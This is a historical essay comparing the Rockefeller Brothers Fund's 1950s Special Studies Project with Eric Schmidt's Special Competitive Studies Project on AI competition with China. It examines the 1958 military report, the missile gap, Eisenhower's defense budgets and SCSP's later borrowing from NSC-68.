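# The Rockefeller Special Studies Project as the model for Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project

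## The two projects and how they were set up

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a private, non-profit think tank that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded in October 2021. It recommends how the United States should compete in artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies, above all with China. Its name resembles that of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's Special Studies Project (the Rockefeller study), which ran from 1956 to 1961. The Rockefeller study was a private inquiry into America's problems at home and abroad during the Cold War.

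SCSP's leaders say that the older project inspired theirs and that the two periods are alike. Its launch statement quotes Henry Kissinger, the Rockefeller study's first director, as saying that the country was "at a similar historical moment today" (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2021). If competition with China over AI resembles the contest with the Soviet Union, a national effort on the Cold War scale looks like the natural response, but if the resemblance is weak, the comparison makes the subject seem more urgent than is justified. The Rockefeller precedent is also awkward because its best-known report, on military security, is part of the history of the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead, or soon would be, in long-range missiles.

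The annual reports that the Fund printed in the 1950s are the best source for dates, money and names, but they are unreliable on the project's influence because the trustees were describing their own work. Later recollections are useful for motives but unreliable on chronology. SCSP's own documents show whom its leaders employ and what they claim, but not whether those claims are true. Testing the two projects' claims requires outside measures of Soviet missiles in the 1950s and of Chinese and American AI today.

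### The Rockefeller study

Nelson Rockefeller, a grandson of the founder of Standard Oil, was 47 at the start of 1956 and had just left the White House. He was a Republican who had worked for presidents of both parties. Under Franklin Roosevelt he ran a wartime office for Latin American affairs and then became an assistant secretary of state. He chaired an advisory board on foreign aid for Harry Truman. Dwight Eisenhower made him under-secretary of the new Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and, in 1954, his special assistant for foreign affairs. Rockefeller was also president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, the foundation through which he and his siblings had pooled some of their giving since 1940. (The much older Rockefeller Foundation, which his grandfather endowed in 1913, is a separate body.)

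Rockefeller found both the method and the director of the later study through his White House job. Before Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders at Geneva in 1955, Rockefeller gathered academics for confidential panel meetings at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia. The panel came up with "Open Skies", a proposal that the two powers exchange military blueprints and inspect each other's territory from the air, so that neither would have to fear a surprise attack. Henry Kissinger, a young Harvard professor who took part, impressed Rockefeller, who later credited him with an important part in the idea.

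In his *Statement to the Senate Rules Committee*, given at the hearings on his nomination as vice president, Rockefeller (1974) said he had left Washington with "a very uneasy feeling about our national security". He also wanted a fresh look at the economy and social programs, so by his account he asked Kissinger to take leave from Harvard and organize a review of the country's position at home and abroad. Kissinger needed some persuading but agreed to six months.

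Rockefeller's explanation for his resignation doesn't fit the dates. He said he resigned because, in the months after Sputnik, he saw the Soviet Union moving fast in missiles and thought the American response too small. But Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, was launched in October 1957, and the Eisenhower Library's catalogue entry on Rockefeller's White House years says he resigned in 1955 because he wanted to run for elected office. The same entry mentions his push for a larger nuclear and space program, so the disagreement over defense was probably real and he was wrong only about Sputnik's timing. Both motives may have played a part. A broad study of national problems would be useful to someone with political ambitions, and Rockefeller ran for governor of New York in 1958 and won. The study began more than a year before Sputnik made its military report famous.

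The trustees originally planned a short project. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *1956 Report* (1956) announced that it would look 10 to 15 years ahead, finish in the fall of 1957, and publish its reports at the end. The Fund usually gave grants to other organizations, but it ran this project itself and spent $98,560 on it in the first year. Rockefeller put the eventual cost at about $1 million, which is somewhat over $10 million in today's money and a little more than a quarter of what the Fund contributed to all causes in 1956.

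### Panels and reports

The Rockefeller project had an overall panel of leaders from business, the professions, labor and science, who considered material that experts prepared for them. Seven panels worked under it, each on its own subject, and only one dealt mainly with military matters. According to the Rockefeller Brothers Fund (1960), more than a hundred people served in all. Their tasks were to define the major problems and opportunities ahead, clarify the national purposes that should guide the response, and work out principles on which to base policy.

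Dean Rusk, who chaired the panel on foreign policy, was president of the Rockefeller Foundation. The University of Georgia's *I. Rockefeller Foundation, 1952-1961* catalogues his office files, which contain letters to and from Kissinger and papers on Rusk's confirmation as secretary of state, the post he took up under John F. Kennedy in 1961. John Gardner, who chaired the panel on education, was president of another large foundation, the Carnegie Corporation. The military panel included Edward Teller, the physicist best known for helping to develop the hydrogen bomb, and Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time* and *Life*. Nearly all of these members already belonged to the establishment they were advising. They had ready access to government, and Luce also had access to millions of readers.

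The reports came out in an order quite different from the panels' numbering:

| Published | Report | Panel | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1958 | *International Security: The Military Aspect* | II | Kissinger directed the panel's work |
| 1958 | *The Challenge to America: Its Economic and Social Aspects* | IV | Thomas McCabe |
| 1958 | *Foreign Economic Policy for the Twentieth Century* | III | Milton Katz |
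| 1958 | *The Pursuit of Excellence: Education and the Future of America* | V | John Gardner |
| Late 1959 | *The Mid-Century Challenge to U.S. Foreign Policy* | I | Dean Rusk |
| 1960 | *The Power of the Democratic Idea* | VI | James Perkins |
| 1961 | *Prospect for America* (the six reports in one volume) | All six | – |
| Never | Report on the moral framework of national purpose | VII | Richard McKeon |

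Accounts of the project disagree on three points, and the Fund's own papers mostly settle them.

Accounts differ on whether the Special Studies Project ended in 1960 or 1961. The sixth report appeared in 1960, and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund finished preparing the collected volume that year. The Fund dates the book itself to 1961 and notes that it carried new introductory material (Rockefeller Brothers Fund, 1964). The panels therefore ended in 1960 and the project as a whole in 1961, which is also the date the Fund uses in its own short history. Rockefeller's recollection that the last report came out in 1959 is wrong.

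The Fund set up seven panels and published the reports of six. The economist Robert Heilbroner wrote the seventh panel's report, on the moral framework of national purpose, but it never appeared. The Fund kept using the project's name, and in March 1965 it published a "seventh" Special Studies report, on the finances of theater, music and dance. That report came from a new panel under John D. Rockefeller 3rd and was unrelated to the unpublished one.

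Nelson Rockefeller and Henry Kissinger began the project and ran it for about its first two years, but others finished it. SCSP describes the study as "led by Henry Kissinger", and the Fund's short history also has him directing it, with no end date. The Panel II report, presumably in a printing later than the first, gives his term as director as ending on 30 June 1958. At most four of the six reports were out by then. The reports on foreign policy and on democracy, and the collected volume, all came later. Rockefeller remembered Kissinger's six months stretching to three years, which is about a year too long. Laurance Rockefeller took over the chairmanship from his brother Nelson in May 1958, as the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *1958 Report* (1958) records.

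The sales figure needs similar care. In a short account of its history, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund says the project produced a book for general readers that sold over 400,000 copies. As worded, this counts only *Prospect for America*, not the separate reports. At the end of 1959, before the collected volume existed, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund (1959) put the distribution of the first five reports at about 500,000 copies in English, in the United States and abroad. Distribution is a looser measure than sales, since organizations took copies in bulk to pass on. The National Education Association, for example, gave 35,000 copies of the education report to its member associations in 40 states. The two totals are close enough that someone may later have attached a count of the reports to the book. If only one number is used, the 1959 figure is safer because the Fund printed it at the time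 and explained what it covered.

Either number is remarkable for a set of policy papers, and the Fund worked to reach it. From early on, the project addressed the public as much as the government. Doubleday, a commercial publisher, sold the reports individually, broadcasters and newspapers discussed them, and the Fund supplied teachers and discussion groups with a printed study guide. The report on foreign economic policy also appeared in Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese, with the Organization of American States as the main sponsor.

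### SCSP

Schmidt came to national security from business, having been Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and then its executive chairman. In 2016 Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, asked him to serve on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. Two years later Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body to advise the president and Congress on what AI meant for national security, and Schmidt chaired it. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners warned that America was not ready to defend itself or to compete in an age of AI. The commission closed in early October 2021, and on 5 October Schmidt announced SCSP.

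Much of SCSP's staff came from the commission. Its chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, had been NSCAI's executive director. Before that he was chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, Donald Trump's national security adviser, and had held several Pentagon posts. The December 2025 version of SCSP's staff page, *Meet the SCSP team*, has biographies of 23 other staff members, 14 of whom had worked for NSCAI. These 14 include the chief operating officer, the chief of staff, the legal director and the head of communications, most of whom had done much the same job at the commission.

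Rockefeller also brought one professor, Kissinger, and the panel format used at Quantico with him from government, while Schmidt started with an experienced team and the conclusions it had already published. SCSP therefore probably did not begin by asking what the country's main problems were, as the Rockefeller panels were supposed to.

The board points the same way. At the launch it had four members besides Schmidt:

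- Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense and Schmidt's co-chair at NSCAI
- Michèle Flournoy, under-secretary of defense for policy in the Obama administration
- Nadia Schadlow, deputy national security adviser for strategy in the first Trump administration
- Mac Thornberry, a Republican former congressman who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee

The project can fairly claim to be bipartisan, but the four came from a narrower range of fields than the Rockefeller study's overall panel. All four made their names in defense and national security, while the Rockefeller panel drew on business, labor, science and the professions. The four were still in place in December 2025, by then called the board of advisors, with Schmidt as chair and Bajraktari as president and chief executive.

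SCSP gets other kinds of expertise from a longer list of outside advisers. It named 43 current and former advisers on the same page, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies technology and work; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and several technology investors, among them Reid Hoffman and Ben Horowitz. SCSP also borrowed the word "panel" for at least some of its working groups, including an Economy Panel mentioned in one staff biography. Its panels, however, have salaried researchers, and most of the people who write its recommendations are full-time professionals in technology and security policy.

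Schmidt's foundation pays for SCSP, much as the Rockefeller family's fund paid for the earlier study. Both donors were very rich men with recent experience of government, and both chaired their projects. A project funded this way does not have to please a department or a congressional committee, and the donor largely chooses its subject. Rockefeller's fortune came from oil and real estate, neither of which was the main subject of his panels. Schmidt made his at Google, one of the companies now competing to build advanced AI, so SCSP's recommendations bear much more closely on the industry that made its founder rich.

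## What the Rockefeller military report warned of and what happened next

The Panel II report, on military security, came out on Sunday 5 January 1958, ahead of the other reports. Sputnik, launched three months earlier, had given it a ready audience. Time's *The USSR's Challenge* (1958) called it careful and levelheaded, the product of 14 months' work by a panel of 19. Henry Luce, the magazine's publisher, was on the panel, so the praise was not disinterested.

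### The argument

The panel's first complaint was that American strategy had fallen behind military technology. Since 1953 Eisenhower had relied on "massive retaliation", the threat to answer aggression with nuclear weapons, probably against the aggressor's own territory. The policy saved money because it needed fewer soldiers. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, the Army shrank from 1.5 million men to 1 million in his first term. But the threat became less believable once the Soviet Union could respond with nuclear weapons of its own, as it could by 1957. Few people would expect a president to risk American cities over a small war in Asia. The panel therefore wanted forces that could fight limited wars, as well as a nuclear force that could survive a surprise attack. Kissinger had made much the same argument in a book published in 1957, as had General Maxwell Taylor,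 the Army's chief of staff, inside the Pentagon.

The second claim was that the United States was losing its lead. According to Time's summary, it had "perhaps a two-year clear superiority" in striking power, and that was slipping away. This part of the report can be tested most directly against later evidence because it includes a rough date.

The panel also thought that a rich and growing economy could support a larger military budget, and that security should come before the usual budget limits. Eisenhower disagreed on principle. He thought that a sound economy was itself part of national security, and that heavy spending and the controls that might come with it could damage the way of life the armed forces were there to defend.

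Finally, the panel treated Sputnik as a symptom of a complacency that had set in well before October 1957 and that launching an American satellite wouldn't cure. Many politicians said something similar that winter. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, joked that the American satellite might come with chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers.

The panel's main organizational proposal was to put all fighting forces into unified commands, each combining Army, Navy and Air Force units under one commander responsible for a mission or region. The separate services would only recruit, train and supply the forces. The panel wanted to stop them from planning separate wars and from buying rival weapons for the same job, as they were doing with missiles.

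### The price

An Associated Press dispatch, printed as The Harvard Crimson's *Studies Group Seeks $3 Billion Annual Defense Funds Increase* (1958), put the cost at about $3 billion more "each year for the next several years". The phrase can be read in two ways that lead to very different budgets. The natural starting point is $38 billion, the annual limit on defense spending that Eisenhower set in July 1957 for the rest of his term.

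| | First year | Second year | Third year | Extra cost over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rise of $3 billion | $41 billion | $41 billion | $41 billion | $9 billion |
| Further $3 billion added every year | $41 billion | $44 billion | $47 billion | $18 billion |

A single $3 billion rise would have lifted spending by about 8% and kept it there, while adding another $3 billion each year would have raised it 24% by the third year. The Associated Press's wording fits both readings, and it remains unclear which is right. Describing the request as modest or huge assumes one of them.

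### The Gaither report

Much of this was already familiar in Washington, because a secret government study had reached similar conclusions two months earlier. Eisenhower had appointed the Gaither committee, named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, in April 1957 to consider a $40 billion proposal for shelters against nuclear attack. The history *Eisenhower for Our Time* describes how the committee went well beyond that request and reviewed the whole nuclear balance. The committee concluded that the Soviet Union had probably already passed the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It warned that by 1959 a Soviet missile attack might catch the American bomber force almost defenseless.

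The Gaither committee wanted to disperse and shelter the bombers, raise the planned first batch of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and quadruple the planned number of shorter-range missiles to 240. It put the cost of its most urgent measures at $3–5 billion a year for five years. If the Rockefeller panel wanted spending raised once and held there, its request matched the low end of that range, but if it wanted a further rise each year, it was asking for more than the Gaither committee from the second year on.

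Eisenhower discussed the Gaither report with the National Security Council on 7 November. He explained that he would not adopt the whole program, though a group in the Kremlin probably would, regardless of what it did to the people. The findings leaked, and the *Washington Post* published a summary in December. Newspaper readers therefore learned little new about the danger from the Rockefeller report in January, but it gave them an unclassified account with well-known names attached, sold by a commercial publisher.

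### Eisenhower's response

Eisenhower is unlikely to have adopted the Rockefeller report wholesale in his State of the Union address, though some accounts say he did. He gave the address on 9 January, only four days after the report came out. The Press (1957), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that in late December his press secretary, James Hagerty, had said the defense passages would draw on the Gaither committee, on a group under the president's science adviser, James Killian, and on the president's own estimate of the situation. Hagerty may have left out other influences, but the drafting was clearly well under way before the Rockefeller panel published anything.

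Even earlier, in the weeks after Sputnik, Eisenhower had agreed to some increases in defense spending, provided the budget stayed under $40 billion. Time reported that fall that the $38 billion ceiling no longer held and that spending of $39.5–40 billion was likely in the next fiscal year.

The January budget fell within that range. Eisenhower asked Congress for $39.1 billion in new authority for the military in fiscal 1959, which began in July 1958, and expected to spend $39.8 billion. The *1959 Budget in Brief* also lists $1.3 billion to be added at once to the 1958 budget, with most of the new money intended for missiles, the nuclear force and research. Planned spending was $1.8 billion, or a little under 5%, above the old ceiling. That is about 60% of the increase the Rockefeller panel wanted if its $3 billion was a flat rise, and a smaller share if the rise was meant to accumulate.

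Eisenhower went back to Congress in April for another $1.59 billion, after the services had argued over their rival missile programs. Congress eventually voted $39.84 billion for fiscal 1959, still more than $1 billion short of the panel's first-year figure. The president's critics did not think he had given in. Johnson had told a closed Senate hearing in mid-January that the executive "has not yet proposed any increase", the N.Z. Press Association reported. The budget figures contradict him, and he wanted to be president himself, but he probably would not have made this complaint if Eisenhower had just accepted the Rockefeller program.

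The case for the report's influence is stronger on unified commands, where the reforms that followed closely matched the panel's proposal. Eisenhower announced in his State of the Union address that he would soon propose reforms, and he sent Congress the details on 3 April 1958. His plan put all operational forces under unified commands or "specified" commands, which draw mainly on one service. Orders would run from the president and the secretary of defense through the Joint Chiefs to the commanders, and the service departments would drop out of the chain of command. Congress passed most of this plan as the Defense Reorganization Act, which Eisenhower signed on 6 August.

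But the reform also had other sources. On 10 December General Thomas White, the Air Force chief, had urged the Joint Chiefs to study reorganization, and within a week they had set up a committee. Eisenhower, who had commanded a joint force in the Second World War, believed that feuding between the services was undermining public confidence in military leaders just when Sputnik was causing alarm. Rockefeller could also advise him directly, since he still chaired the president's advisory committee on government organization. The report probably helped by making the idea look respectable and bipartisan to Congress and the public, but it seems unlikely to have changed the president's mind.

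How much the reform achieved is also doubtful. The Joint Chiefs' historians found no obvious improvement in how the chiefs worked afterwards, and the services continued to disagree. The historians judged that the office of the secretary of defense gained the most.

### The missile gap

The Rockefeller panel warned about the military balance as a whole, but the public argument soon narrowed to how many ICBMs each side had. The Soviet Union had announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957, and the United States took 15 months to match the missile's range. In the meantime, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried hard to suggest that Soviet missiles were already operational.

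American intelligence agencies found it very hard to tell whether they were. The forecasts below come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and records published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

| When the agencies made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 by mid-1960, and 500 two or three years after that |
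| 1960 | For mid-1961: 150 (CIA), 50 (Army and Navy) or 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers; about 50 according to the Air Force |

In late 1958 the Pentagon expected to have 123 ICBMs ready by mid-1962, when the Soviet Union might have about 500. This difference, known as the missile gap, was between an American plan and a guess about a Soviet one, though politicians often spoke as if the missiles were already deployed.

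Flights by the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, had given Eisenhower some reason to doubt the guess. *Eisenhower for Our Time* says he knew the Soviet program was still at an early stage. The Joint Chiefs' historians are more cautious. They say the flights, which ended in May 1960 when the Soviets shot down a U-2, had not covered enough ground to show conclusively whether a large deployment was under way. Their account fits better with the wide spread of the 1960 forecasts, since the agencies had the U-2 photographs when they made them. Eisenhower's confidence was a good judgment based on incomplete evidence, and he couldn't explain it in public without exposing the flights.

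The uncertainty ended in September 1961, under John F. Kennedy. New evidence, chiefly from satellites, allowed the agencies to identify Soviet ICBM bases positively for the first time. In the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), they cut the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers able to reach the United States, and expected little growth over the next few months. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, as the Air Force usually did when the numbers went down. (It was also the service that operated the American ICBMs.)

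Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans as a consultant to the Pentagon in 1961, writes in his 2017 book *The Doomsday Machine* that the new estimate credited the Soviet Union with four ICBMs, against about forty on the American side. The published text does not give the figure four. At the low end of their range, the analysts allowed for "a few launchers" at the Soviet test range and perhaps at Plesetsk in the north, which is compatible with four. The text gives no American total, so Ellsberg's forty has to rest on other evidence.

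The missile gap favored the United States in both versions, but by different amounts. With forty American missiles, the lead was ten to one by Ellsberg's account, and between less than two to one and four to one by the 1961 estimate's own range.

According to the same estimate, the Soviet Union had about 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. The Soviet missile program was large and serious, but American analysts had been wrong about which missiles it was building in quantity, and so about which countries those missiles threatened first.

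### Whether the warning was reasonable

The Rockefeller panel's forecast turned out to be wrong, but it was arguably reasonable at the time. The panel published its report less than a month after U.S. intelligence agencies had secretly forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs, so its alarm was in line with the official view. The Soviet Union was secretive, its rockets were visibly powerful, and its leader was boasting about them. Most of the panel had no access to U-2 photographs.

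The warning also came with an "unless", so the panel deserves credit if the United States stayed ahead because it heeded the warning. This defense partly explains the American side of the comparison, since missile programs did speed up after Sputnik, but extra American spending does not explain why the Soviet Union lacked those 500 missiles. The 1961 analysts traced the small Soviet force to a decision Moscow had probably made in about 1958 to build only a few of its first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and wait for a better design.

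The defense is also weaker for the conclusions than for the forecast. Counting missiles made the American position look worse than it was, because both countries relied mainly on bombers in the late 1950s. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Eisenhower in early 1959 that the American bomber force was four times the size of the Soviet one and "ten times as good". Early in 1960 the intelligence agencies judged that even a perfect surprise attack the following year would probably leave enough bombers in the air to retaliate. The historian David Snead makes the related criticism that the Gaither committee worked out what the Soviet Union might be able to do without asking how likely it was to take the risk. The Rockefeller panel's rough two-year deadline is open to the same objection.

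Eisenhower looked at much the same forecasts and chose a smaller increase. The historian Robert Divine thought Eisenhower handled the public badly but concluded that events had justified his restraint. The panel's warning was reasonable in January 1958, but Eisenhower's response was better, even given what was known at the time. The warning also became harder to excuse each year it was repeated.

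### The 1960 campaign

Nelson Rockefeller, by then governor of New York, kept repeating the report's warning. In 1959 he explored a run for the Republican presidential nomination but gave up that December, when the party's leaders stayed with Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice president. He still pressed for more defense spending. On 19 July 1960, as the Republicans gathered in Chicago, he asked their platform committee to support another $3.5 billion for the military and civil defense. "There can be no price tag on peace," he told them, according to *Rockefeller Calls For More Arms Spending*, a newspaper report of the day. Eisenhower had recently said that he did not think America's defense problems necessarily called for more money.

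Nixon needed Rockefeller's support and flew to New York a few days later. The two men agreed on a 14-point statement that called for a stronger defense effort. Conservatives were furious at what they saw as a surrender, and Eisenhower objected to the implication that his defense policy had fallen short. Kennedy was also using the missile gap to attack Eisenhower's defense record. Rockefeller, the chairman of a private study, had helped make his own party's president look weak on defense before an election that Kennedy won.

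SCSP's *Special Studies Project*, a short history on its website, leaves this out and describes the Rockefeller study's aim as to "build a new national consensus". The historian John Andrew instead titled his 1998 article on the project "Cracks in the Consensus". Both descriptions are partly right. The panels got Republicans and Democrats, businessmen and scientists to sign the same reports, and several of their military ideas, including more attention to limited war, became policy under Kennedy. But nearly everyone in American politics already agreed that the Soviet Union was the main danger. They disagreed about how much to spend on meeting it, and on that question the panel opposed the president.

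## What Schmidt's project says it took from the Rockefeller study

Schmidt presented the Rockefeller study as his inspiration from the first day. In its launch statement of 5 October 2021, the Special Competitive Studies Project credited Nelson Rockefeller and Kissinger with bringing leading thinkers together to revitalize American society and restore a bipartisan security strategy. The statement then quotes Kissinger's remark about a "similar historical moment". He did not explain the similarity, adding only that the country needed deep analysis and urgent action "or our destiny will be shaped for us". Nobody quoted in the statement mentions China. Schmidt talked about the federal money that had helped pay for his graduate work in computer science and about the government's need for help with new technologies.

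### Kissinger's letter

Kissinger gave his reasons a year later, in a letter at the front of SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), the project's first main report. He named two developments that "mirror" the situation of the 1950s: the growing competition for strategic advantage between the United States and China, and the advance of AI and other new technologies, which he expected to affect the economy, the military balance and society. He also thought democracies were losing confidence in their own system of government.

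These resemblances are real but very general. Britain and Germany before 1914 also had an intensifying rivalry and fast-changing military technology, so these two features alone do not make the 1950s the right comparison. Kissinger was also not a neutral judge, since he was recommending a project modeled on one he had directed.

He is more specific about the original study's purpose, writing that *Prospect for America* was meant to explain issues that "may have been hard for the government to tell the American people". This is partly right, because Eisenhower had kept the Gaither report secret, but he also withheld the more reassuring evidence from the U-2 flights.

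### Method, purpose and framing

In their preface to the same report, Schmidt and Bajraktari called the Rockefeller study "a nearly perfect model for the level of ambition befitting our challenges". This claim concerns only the scale of the effort. They traced SCSP's ideas to NSCAI, the congressional commission they had both just left. The commission had dealt with AI, they explained, and SCSP would also cover the many other technologies that mattered to the rivalry with China. Most of the agenda therefore came from the commission, but they took a method, a purpose and a way of framing the problem from the Rockefeller study.

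The method was to gather experts from industry, universities and government into panels. SCSP set up six, on technology platforms, the economy, society, foreign policy, defense and intelligence. Half focus mainly on matters abroad, much like the Rockefeller study, where three of the seven panels dealt with foreign policy, defense or foreign trade. The domestic subjects differ more. The Rockefeller study had one panel on education, one on democracy and another on the moral basis of national purpose. SCSP's staff treated even domestic AI regulation as one of six challenges the United States "must win", partly because Europe and China were already writing their own rules.

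The purpose was to restore national unity and confidence. Schmidt and Bajraktari hoped to help build what the Rockefeller panelists had called a "working consensus", which would let a large and varied democracy conduct its business. SCSP's web page *What We Do* describes the aim as recapturing the "competitive mindset and unifying national mission" of earlier periods. The Rockefeller study is a discouraging precedent, since its panel on national purpose was the only one whose report never appeared. The reasons may have been particular to that panel, but describing a shared purpose seems to have been harder than describing a defense program.

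SCSP took from the Rockefeller study the framing of an ideological rival in a new technological age, and it relies on this more than on anything else it borrowed. Schmidt and Bajraktari described competition with China as the defining feature of world politics. They conceded that without such a competitor, many of the new technologies might look like matters for cooperation or ordinary business. Their case for national action on batteries, biotechnology or wireless networks therefore depends heavily on how dangerous China is. If the danger is smaller than they think, some of their proposals might still be good economic policy but would be much less urgent.

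SCSP's staff put a limit on the comparison. In the introduction to the 2022 report, they wrote of how America organizes innovation that the United States "cannot rerun the Cold War playbook and hope it works". After the Second World War, government, industry and universities worked closely together, in an arrangement associated with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research. Since then the government's share of research spending has fallen, and venture capitalists, who tend to avoid projects that take decades, have become much more important. The staff concluded that the government would need a new kind of partnership with private companies and investors.

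The staff sensibly doubted that the old methods would work again, but they did not question whether the rivalry was of the same kind. A few pages later, under the heading "We Have Been Here Before", they listed the Cold War among the tests the country had passed.

### Who stands behind the text

The two projects look most alike in their organization charts, but they differ a good deal in what their panels produced and who took responsibility for it.

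| | Rockefeller study | SCSP, up to its 2022 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patron | The Rockefeller family's fund | Schmidt's foundation |
| Panels | Seven, under an overall panel; more than 100 people served | Six; 26 meetings with more than 225 experts |
| Output | Six panel reports, later collected in one book | One long report, with panel reports promised |
| Audience | The general public as well as government | Mainly policymakers, with an appeal to the public |
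| Who stands behind the text | Panel members, who signed | SCSP's staff |

The last row matters most for the claim of consensus. By signing their report, the members of the Rockefeller military panel declared themselves in "substantial agreement" with it. They could still dislike a particular paragraph, but they had publicly accepted the main argument. Newspaper readers could see that Edward Teller and Henry Luce had both signed, and could hold them to it later.

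SCSP's staff wrote the 2022 report themselves, as a synthesis of what they had heard. They say so near the front, where they thank the people they consulted and add that "not everyone we have engaged with may endorse this report". The staff also counted more than 400 other conversations with people in business, universities, civil society and government. These figures are evidence of wide consultation, but not of how many of the 225 experts agreed with the report, since someone who attended one meeting and objected to everything would still be counted.

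The consultation also seems to have been fairly limited. The 26 meetings took place over 11 months, a little over four for each panel. The Rockefeller military panel had 19 members and spent 14 months on a single report. SCSP could work faster because it had full-time researchers and the commission's earlier findings, but four meetings leave little time for people who disagree to change one another's minds.

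SCSP's way of working has some merit, because committees often reach agreement by making their language vague, and a small staff can write something clearer and more consistent. The Rockefeller signatures were also weaker evidence of consensus than they seemed, since most of the signers came from the same establishment and the president disagreed with them about money. Still, the signatures were evidence that the signers agreed with each other, which SCSP's report lacks. Schmidt and Bajraktari accurately wrote that their project would "help to build" a consensus, since in 2022 they had a bipartisan board and a long list of contacts but were still hoping for consensus.

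### The missing military warning

Schmidt and Bajraktari mostly quoted hopeful passages from the Rockefeller study. They also included its general warning that a nation without a sense of purpose would be "engulfed in events shaped by others", which does not mention the military balance. They praised the study for treating competition as a "struggle for something" and for expressing faith that free people working voluntarily would outdo nations acting under compulsion. They contrasted this faith with what they called "a long history of misguided anxiety" about whether a free society could compete with a dictatorship.

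The study's best-known report, from the military panel, warned that the country's clear lead might last only about two more years. Schmidt and Bajraktari do not mention this warning or the missile gap in the preface. Neither does Kissinger, who directed the panel's work, in his letter, nor the staff in their introduction.

The Rockefeller panel was alarmed, but its members thought a free country could win, provided it spent more and organized itself better. SCSP's staff combined alarm and confidence in the same way. Their introduction begins with a long description of an American defeat, in which China annexes Taiwan, cuts off the supply of advanced chips and plunges the United States into a depression. It ends with a list of American advantages, including universities, capital markets and allies. In this respect, they followed the Rockefeller study more closely than the preface suggests.

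The outcome of the earlier warning deserved a mention because SCSP issued a dated warning of its own. Its staff called 2025–2030 the critical window, and gave several reasons:

- China's economic and demographic prospects would worsen after 2030, which might make its leaders readier to take risks before then.
- The Chinese military was building the capability to invade Taiwan within the decade.
- Companies and countries would soon settle which technology platforms the world used, and governments would settle the rules for them.
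- The next presidential term would begin in 2025, with only one full legislative cycle left before it.

The Rockefeller panel feared a rival that would keep gaining, while SCSP's case rests partly on a rival that may expect to decline. This makes SCSP's argument harder to test. The staff could have said China was catching up if it had grown faster than expected, and could say it was becoming desperate when it slowed. In 2024 they did suggest that economic trouble might make China more aggressive. Both claims could be true, but if good and bad news about China are treated as equally alarming, the argument needs more support than a date.

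### The turn to NSC-68

SCSP wrote its next major report, *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), in the style of a different Cold War document, NSC-68. This top-secret paper of April 1950 called for a large military build-up against the Soviet Union. Kissinger himself declassified it, and the copy that Air Force Magazine published in 2004 dates its release to 27 February 1975, when he was secretary of state. *Vision for Competitiveness* opens with a tribute to Kissinger, who had died in November 2023. Schmidt and Bajraktari now wrote that the project drew its inspiration "in part" from the Rockefeller study.

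President Truman had ordered the review behind NSC-68 in January 1950, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and the Communists won the civil war in China. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the drafting. His team considered carrying on as before, withdrawing from the world, and going to war, but recommended rapidly building up the free world's strength. They warned that without the build-up, the growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal might create a disastrous situation in 1954.

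In SCSP's *Preface* to the 2024 report, the staff say they admired the "purpose, clarity, and structure" of NSC-68. They copied its structure closely, as the section titles of the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) show:

| NSC-68 | The 2024 report |
|---|---|
| Background of the Present World Crisis | The same words, followed by "The Existential Challenge of the Axis of Disruptors" |
| The Fundamental Purpose of the United States | The same title |
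| The Fundamental Design of the Kremlin | The Fundamental Designs of Beijing, with similar parts on Moscow, Tehran and Pyongyang |
| Possible Courses of Action | What Courses of Action are Plausible? |

SCSP's staff also borrowed phrases. Nitze's team had written that "two complex sets of factors" were changing the distribution of power. The first was the collapse of the old empires, which left two great powers, and the second was the Soviet Union's hostile faith. SCSP's staff used the same words for the arrival of AI and the technological contest with China.

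The pattern doesn't fit perfectly, because NSC-68 concerned one enemy with one design, while SCSP had to describe four governments, which it called an "Axis of Disruptors". The staff admitted that this was a tacit coalition whose members might not yet be coordinating their actions. They also dropped NSC-68's option of starting a war.

NSC-68 is a very different model from the Rockefeller study. The Rockefeller panels were supposed to identify the country's problems and explain them to the public, while Nitze's job was to get a decision out of the government. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, later wrote that the aim was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". SCSP's staff quote this line without objecting to it.

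The contrast between secret and public is only partial. James Graham Wilson, in the chapter *NSC-68* of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, writes that Nitze wanted Truman to release the paper to win public support for higher spending. Nitze later said that only 1% of it was sensitive. He had classified it largely to keep it away from Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, who had promised Truman to hold costs down. Nitze also kept the cost out of the text. He had in mind about $50 billion a year for defense and related programs, while Truman had proposed $13 billion for defense in the coming year. Nitze admitted in 1953 that officials would never have approved the paper if they had seen the $50 billion figure.

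The main objection to NSC-68 as a model for a think tank is that it was advocacy by people who already knew what they wanted and hid the cost from colleagues who might have objected. The Rockefeller panel, whatever its mistakes, published its request for an extra $3 billion a year, so readers could argue about it.

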